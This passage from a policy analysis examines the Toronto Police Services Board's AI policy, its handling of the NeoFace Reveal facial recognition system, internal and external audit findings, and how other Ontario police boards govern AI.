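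The guiding principle of meaningful engagement requires engagement before the Service adopts a tool. Under the evaluation rules, the Chief must report the results of the post-deployment consultation on a high-risk tool to the Board within 15 months of full deployment, and again within 27 months. The public draft required only the first report. For a moderate-risk tool, the Chief reports concerns that people have raised but does not have to seek them out.

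Thomas had advised public deliberation about secrecy, but the Toronto Police Services Board wrote a general standard. If full transparency "may unduly endanger" investigative techniques or operations, the Service will try to publish as much as possible, enough to assure the public that the tool is reliable and its use justified. The policy does not specify who decides when this exception applies, so in practice the Service will usually decide first.

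It is also unclear whether the exception extends to the register. The register clause covers "all" high-, moderate- and low-risk tools, with no exemption for covert ones. Read strictly, it requires the Service to list even a secret surveillance tool, though the Service could omit operational details. That would be sensible, because knowing that the police own a tool rarely helps anyone evade it. But the Service could cite the general exception to leave the tool out, and the public would have no way of knowing.

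### AI evidence in criminal trials

The Law Commission of Ontario asked the Board to acknowledge that output from some AI tools might be used in criminal investigations and prosecutions. Any such output the prosecution offered at trial would have to meet the usual requirements of due process and evidence law. Thomas thought it might be hard to tell what those requirements meant in a particular case, and he recommended working this out with stakeholders. He also wanted an explicit promise to comply with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the Ontario Human Rights Code and privacy legislation. The policy's principle of legality names the Charter and the Code and otherwise refers to applicable law. The Chief's report must explain how the Service will comply with privacy laws.

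The Board went further on evidence than the acknowledgement Thomas had requested. The public draft already required the Chief's report to analyse, where applicable, how someone might challenge the admissibility of evidence that a tool had generated or affected. The adopted policy keeps this requirement and adds two duties toward the Crown (the prosecution). When a decision made with AI's help may lead to charges, the police must disclose the tool's possible influence to the Crown. The Chief must also have a strategy for telling the Crown about the risks of any AI tool that needs a judge's authorisation or may affect criminal proceedings.

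These duties matter to defendants because Canadian prosecutors must generally give the defence relevant material. A defence lawyer who learns that an investigation began with a facial recognition match can ask how good the photograph was and how many other candidates the software returned. Without that disclosure, the lawyer might see only a later witness identification. The Toronto Police Service says it discloses the use of NeoFace Reveal, and the investigative steps that follow, for prosecutions. Its entries for BriefCam and the plate readers do not mention disclosure, though the duty applies regardless of the tool's rating.

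Whether a tool needs an admissibility analysis depends on its risk rating, because the analysis is part of a report that low-risk tools do not need. The policy therefore requires none for the fingerprint system or BriefCam, even though both exist to help investigators with evidence. This may do little harm for fingerprints, since courts have long experience with them. But BriefCam is newer, and a defendant might well want to argue about what the software failed to flag.

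The defence may not be able to test a tool even if it knows the police used it. Thomas and colleagues concluded in *Regulating AI* that trade secrets should not shield government systems from scrutiny and that governments should write procurement rules accordingly. They cited *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to order disclosure of COMPAS, a proprietary risk assessment tool that the trial judge had partly relied on when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. Toronto's policy requires an evaluation of each vendor, but it does not require the Service to secure a contractual right to disclose how the product works. The Service could therefore tell the Crown everything it knows about a tool and still leave the defence unable to examine it.

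The duty to disclose also depends on officers recognising AI and reporting that they used it. The policy requires the Service to train all members to identify new AI technologies, but Anderson found in 2026 that mandatory training on responsible AI use was still under development. If an officer used an unauthorised chatbot to summarise a witness's statement and did not mention it, the Crown would probably never find out.

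## Independent oversight and the test of facial recognition

Thomas's last recommendation was for outside checks. He wrote that self-governance is not enough for AI systems that affect people's rights or could harm vulnerable groups. The Law Commission of Ontario considered it best practice for "some form of independent monitor" to review, audit and validate higher-risk systems before deployment and regularly during use. Thomas did not say who the monitor should be or what it could do if it found a problem.

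Several bodies can check a police AI tool, and some are more independent than others. The Board's civilian members can refuse a tool, but they get most of their information about it from the Chief. The Service's Audit and Quality Assurance unit can open case files and check who has logged in, but it is part of the Service. An outside body, such as Toronto's Auditor General or the Information and Privacy Commissioner, is closest to what Thomas described, because it neither uses the tool nor works for anyone who does. The Board could claim to fit that description too, since it does not run police operations, but once it had approved a tool it would be reviewing its own decision.

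### The Board's powers

When the Chief asks to adopt a high- or moderate-risk tool, the Toronto Police Services Board can approve it, with or without extra conditions. It can also ask for more analysis, allow only a pilot, or "request or solicit an independent review" of the Chief's recommendations. The public draft did not mention pilots or independent reviews. PIAC had complained that the draft left oversight solely to the Board, a criticism Thomas had also made, and the review clause addresses it.

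This is only a partial answer, because the Board never has to order a review. The policy does not specify who would carry out a review or pay for it, and the clause applies only when the Board is deciding whether to approve a tool. Thomas also wanted regular outside checks while a tool is in use.

The policy also classes a tool that would otherwise be moderate risk as high risk if nobody independent has validated it. This gives vendors only a weak reason to get their products tested, because moderate-risk tools need the Board's approval anyway, and the high-risk rating mainly adds a longer monitoring period and more frequent reviews. The policy doesn't define "independent", so a vendor could argue that a test it had paid for should count.

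The Toronto Police Services Board strengthened the checks that follow deployment, mostly for high-risk tools. It had proposed 12 months of monitoring and a review every five years for both high- and moderate-risk tools. PIAC called five-year reviews far too infrequent. The adopted policy requires 24 months of monitoring and a review every two years for high-risk tools, but keeps the original periods for moderate-risk tools.

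The Chief does nearly all of this work. He proposes the indicators, collects the results and writes the reports, and the Board decides whether the Service may keep using the tool. For a high-risk tool, the last required report is due 27 months after full deployment. Reviews continue every two years after that, but the Chief has to send the Board the results only if the Service has put the tool to a new use. Each tool's mitigation plan must also provide for audits, but the Service's own auditors could carry them out.

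### An expert panel and whistle-blowers

The Board has a lot to do besides AI. The Toronto Police Services Board's *Public Meeting Agenda* (2025) for 4 March lists seven members and items on mobile phone contracts, traffic agents, seven investigations into injuries and an audit of facial recognition. Members with that workload will struggle to question a vendor's accuracy figures. A standing panel of technical, legal and community experts could check those figures for them, and could follow a tool for years after its approval.

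The Board already has a model for this. Its Mental Health and Addictions Advisory Panel, set up in 2019, brings together Board members, police and community representatives. The panel held four regular three-hour meetings in 2024, and it observes training at the police college. The AI policy doesn't create an equivalent panel. The Chief must consult independent experts about riskier tools, but he chooses the experts and reports what they said.

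There is a reasonable case for a provincial panel instead. Police services buy from many of the same companies, so one panel could examine each product once for all of them. Smaller boards also might never find enough experts of their own. But Toronto should not go without a panel until the province creates one, because the Board could start its own and merge it into a provincial body later.

Experts can examine only the tools they know about. The whistle-blowing channel that Kosseim had proposed for members of the Service would have given the Board a source of information outside the formal reporting structure. According to Ricochet Media, Toronto police at first denied using Clearview AI, then admitted a month later that officers had uploaded more than 2,800 photographs. Through such a channel, colleagues who knew about this could have told the Board much sooner.

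The Toronto Police Services Board instead set up a web form, which is for members of the public and does not promise anonymity. The Information and Privacy Commissioner and the Ontario Human Rights Commission have since returned to the issue in their joint AI principles, which call for whistle-blower protections, as the law professor Teresa Scassa noted. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive* dates the principles to 21 January 2026. They are guidance, so the Board can decline this request too.

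### NeoFace Reveal before the policy

NeoFace Reveal is the best test of these controls because it is the only tool the Service rates as high risk. Herhalt (2019), in *Toronto cops using facial recognition software since March 2018*, reported that police had bought it from NEC for $452,000 and were comparing images with about 1.5 million mugshots. Police said it found a possible suspect about half the time, but that figure does not measure how often the lead was correct. The software had also helped identify Dean Lisowick, a victim of the serial killer Bruce McArthur.

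The software scores each mugshot from 0 to 10,000 for its similarity to the image from the investigation and returns up to 200 candidates. An analyst compares the faces by eye and sends any possible match to the investigator, who must find other evidence before arresting anyone. The score plays no part in the analyst's decision. In 2023 the head of the forensic unit said the software was old enough that analysts gave the score "zero weight".

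Because the Service was using NeoFace Reveal before the policy existed, it fell under section 19, which requires the Chief to report any existing high- or moderate-risk tool to the Board as soon as the Service identifies it. The report must explain the tool's risk rating and include a plan to pause the tool within three months, evaluate the risks and any harms, develop a mitigation plan and seek the Board's approval for continued use.

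The adopted policy added the pause. The public draft had required the rest of the plan, but the Service could have kept using a tool for as long as the evaluation took. With the pause, the Service goes without the tool during any delay, so the Chief has a strong reason to finish the work.

Soon after the vote, a Board representative described the policy's reviews of facial recognition to a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The description was accurate for new tools, but the Service's one existing facial recognition system depended on section 19.

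### The January 2024 letters

Almost two years later, on 10 January 2024, two provincial watchdogs wrote to the Board's chair. The Board was to meet the next day to receive the inventory that listed NeoFace Reveal as high risk.

The Ontario Human Rights Commission could not tell whether the meeting materials were meant to be the section 19 report. It knew of no planned pause. It said that if the Chief was seeking approval, the materials did not contain enough information about the pause, the possible harms or the mitigation plan. It warned that failing to address these points would significantly increase the risk of violating Ontario's Human Rights Code.

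Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, worried that the Board might finish its review the next day, before her office published its guidance on facial recognition and mugshot databases. She sent the Board an advance copy. The guidance recommends using such systems only to generate leads about people reasonably suspected of serious offences, testing the whole system for bias, and annually removing records that reflect discriminatory or unlawful policing.

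Kosseim's strongest point was about whose faces were in the database. Police take mugshots when they charge people, and many charges never lead to a conviction. She thought tens or even hundreds of thousands of the mugshots could conceivably belong to people with no convictions and no outstanding charges. Given the racial disparities in Toronto's charges, Black people are probably overrepresented among them. Even an algorithm that was equally accurate for everyone would search Black people's faces out of proportion to their share of the population. She suggested deleting a person's images after a short fixed period, such as a year, if the charges did not end in a conviction.

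No public record has been found of a pause or of a Board vote to approve continued use. The minutes of the January meeting have not been found either, so the Board may have approved the tool then. But according to the Toronto Police Services Board, the update on the agenda came from its executive director, and section 19 requires a report from the Chief. The Toronto Police Service's public entry for NeoFace Reveal describes some safeguards, such as limiting use to two trained analysts, but includes no report from the Chief. Either the Chief never made the section 19 report, or the Service did not post it where the policy requires.

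The human rights commission had said it looked forward to reading the full assessment. If the Service kept running a high-risk tool without the pause or the Board's approval, it ignored one of the clearest instructions in the policy. The Service could argue that NeoFace Reveal already had safeguards and that a pause would have hurt active investigations. Section 19 has no exception for existing safeguards or active investigations, though the Board could have amended it.

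### The internal audit

The Service's auditors had meanwhile examined NeoFace Reveal. A privacy assessment from October 2017 had recommended an audit after a year of use. The auditors sampled searches from 2021 and 2022, and a committee of the Service approved their report on 27 September 2023. They rated their overall findings a moderate risk, listing 10 compliance issues and making 13 recommendations. The Toronto Police Services Board published these results, among others:

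| What the auditors checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Arrest files with no sign of corroborating evidence | 17 of 62 |
| Files missing the analyst's notes on a possible match | 63 of 106 |
| Files with no update on what the investigator did about a possible match | 9 of 106 |
| Cases logged as leading to an arrest when police had made none and had none pending | 30 of 151 |
| Searches for a suspect whom police had already identified | 3 of 150 |
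| Cases with a completed search request form | 151 of 151 |

The first result is the most serious because corroboration is the main protection against arresting someone who merely looks like the suspect. Ricochet Media described the case of Nijeer Parks, a Black man in New Jersey who spent 10 days in jail after investigators misidentified him using another company's software. The missing evidence in Toronto does not prove that officers arrested 17 people on a computer match alone, because they may have had other evidence and failed to record it. Managers did not offer that explanation, however. They wrote that the forensic unit had contacted the investigators whose cases "did not possess the necessary corroborating evidence", and they reminded detectives of the rule. The auditors also found officers entering possible matches as suspects when only the search had identified them.

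The missing notes seem to have a simpler cause, which is workload. Managers said the two analysts could not keep up with clerical tasks while completing priority comparisons, and asked for two more analysts and a clerk. The Service told Ricochet Media in 2025 that the system handled about 4,000 searches a year. Split between two people, that is roughly eight searches each per working day, with up to 200 faces per search. Kosseim had asked the Board in 2021 to make sure that people who check AI output have the time and resources to do it properly, but the adopted policy requires only that they be qualified.

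The audit found problems that no Board member could have spotted in a report from the Chief. Sixteen accounts had access to the system in November 2022, including those of two retired people and six others who no longer used it. Staff fixed this within two days. Everyone who had run a search had completed the required FBI training.

The auditors checked whether staff had followed procedures, who had access and whether the Service had acted on the 2017 privacy assessment. They did not set out to measure how often the matches were right, or whether errors were more common for some racial groups. They also could not verify the forensic unit's figures on searches, possible matches and arrests. The Board would therefore have had little reliable evidence about whether NeoFace Reveal worked well enough to justify its risks.

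The audit also reached the public far too late. The Board put it on the agenda for 4 March 2025, more than 17 months after the Service's committee approved it. In a January 2024 letter, Kosseim urged the Board to wait for the Service to finish its audit of facial recognition controls. The Service had finished it three months earlier, but she evidently did not know that, and neither would anyone else who relied on public documents. The Board's executive director submitted the audit for information only, under a different policy, and did not ask the Board to decide whether the Service could keep using the software.

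### Replacing the software

By then the Service was seeking a replacement for its facial recognition system. In December 2024 it published a request for proposals, which closed on 14 February 2025. It told Ricochet Media that it would use the new system in the same way and with the same scope as the old one. But its 2023 request for information had described a more ambitious system, which was to handle 8,000 to 10,000 images a year and keep a database of unsolved cases, continuously comparing them with new booking photographs.

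At present, an analyst starts each search. The new feature would automatically compare the face of anyone police booked, even for a minor offence, with every unidentified face in the unsolved database. Colin Stairs, the Service's chief information officer, defended the feature by saying that the fingerprint system already works this way and that an analyst would still have to approve every lead. The procedures are comparable, but two people are much more likely to look alike than to share fingerprints, and more automatic comparisons mean more chances for a false match to reach an analyst.

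Under the policy, the successor to NeoFace Reveal counts as new AI technology even if the police use it in the same way, so the Service needs the Board's approval before buying it. The Service's public list still showed NeoFace Reveal in June 2026. If the purchase goes ahead, the Board will have a good opportunity to order an independent review, ideally one that tests accuracy on images like those Toronto investigators submit.

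It should probably also ask about data security. The Toronto Police Service's *Request for Proposal (RFP) # 1701164-24* allows vendors to offer a cloud system instead of one on police premises. Anderson found in May 2026 that the Service did not regularly read its vendors' security reports. Her office reviewed the reports of three vendors, and the Service was unaware of risks that two of them needed to fix.

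Anderson's audit is the nearest Toronto has come to the outside scrutiny that Thomas wanted. It covers AI, but she was auditing the governance of police technology as a whole, so she did not set out to test individual AI tools. She found that the Service still had no regular review of who could access its systems, more than two years after its own auditors had found this problem in NeoFace Reveal. She also recommended that the Service report to the Board any high privacy risk that it has not fully dealt with before a system goes live. For AI tools, that would give the Board a warning that did not depend on the tool's risk rating.

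### The province and other police boards

Thomas and colleagues argued in 2021 that Ontario needed legislation. In 2024 the province introduced Bill 194, which the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario described as establishing AI requirements for public sector entities. The legislature passed it late that year, but it has not produced a set of rules for the police. When London's police board considered its own AI policy, Global News reported that individual boards were responsible for such policies because there was no provincial framework.

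The boards have made different choices. The Durham Regional Police Service Board's *Use of AI* (2024) requires the Chief to get the board's approval before adopting any AI technology, whatever its risk. Under a similar rule, the Toronto board would have considered BriefCam without an argument over its risk rating, but it would also have had to consider a lot of harmless office software. The York Regional Police Services Board focuses on tools with a moderate to high risk of disproportionately affecting some members of the community. London's board will receive an annual report on AI compliance and risk, although the public may see only a summary. The Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* cites the joint principles from the privacy and human rights commissioners and the province's AI directive for its public service.

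Peel came closest to the public deliberation that Thomas had recommended to Toronto. In the fall of 2025, the Peel Police Service Board held livestreamed consultations in the regional council chambers on human rights, predictive policing and privacy. A deputy chief sat on the panels with academics who study policing. The board's report on the sessions includes a formal response from an independent anti-racism committee, so readers can compare the two accounts.
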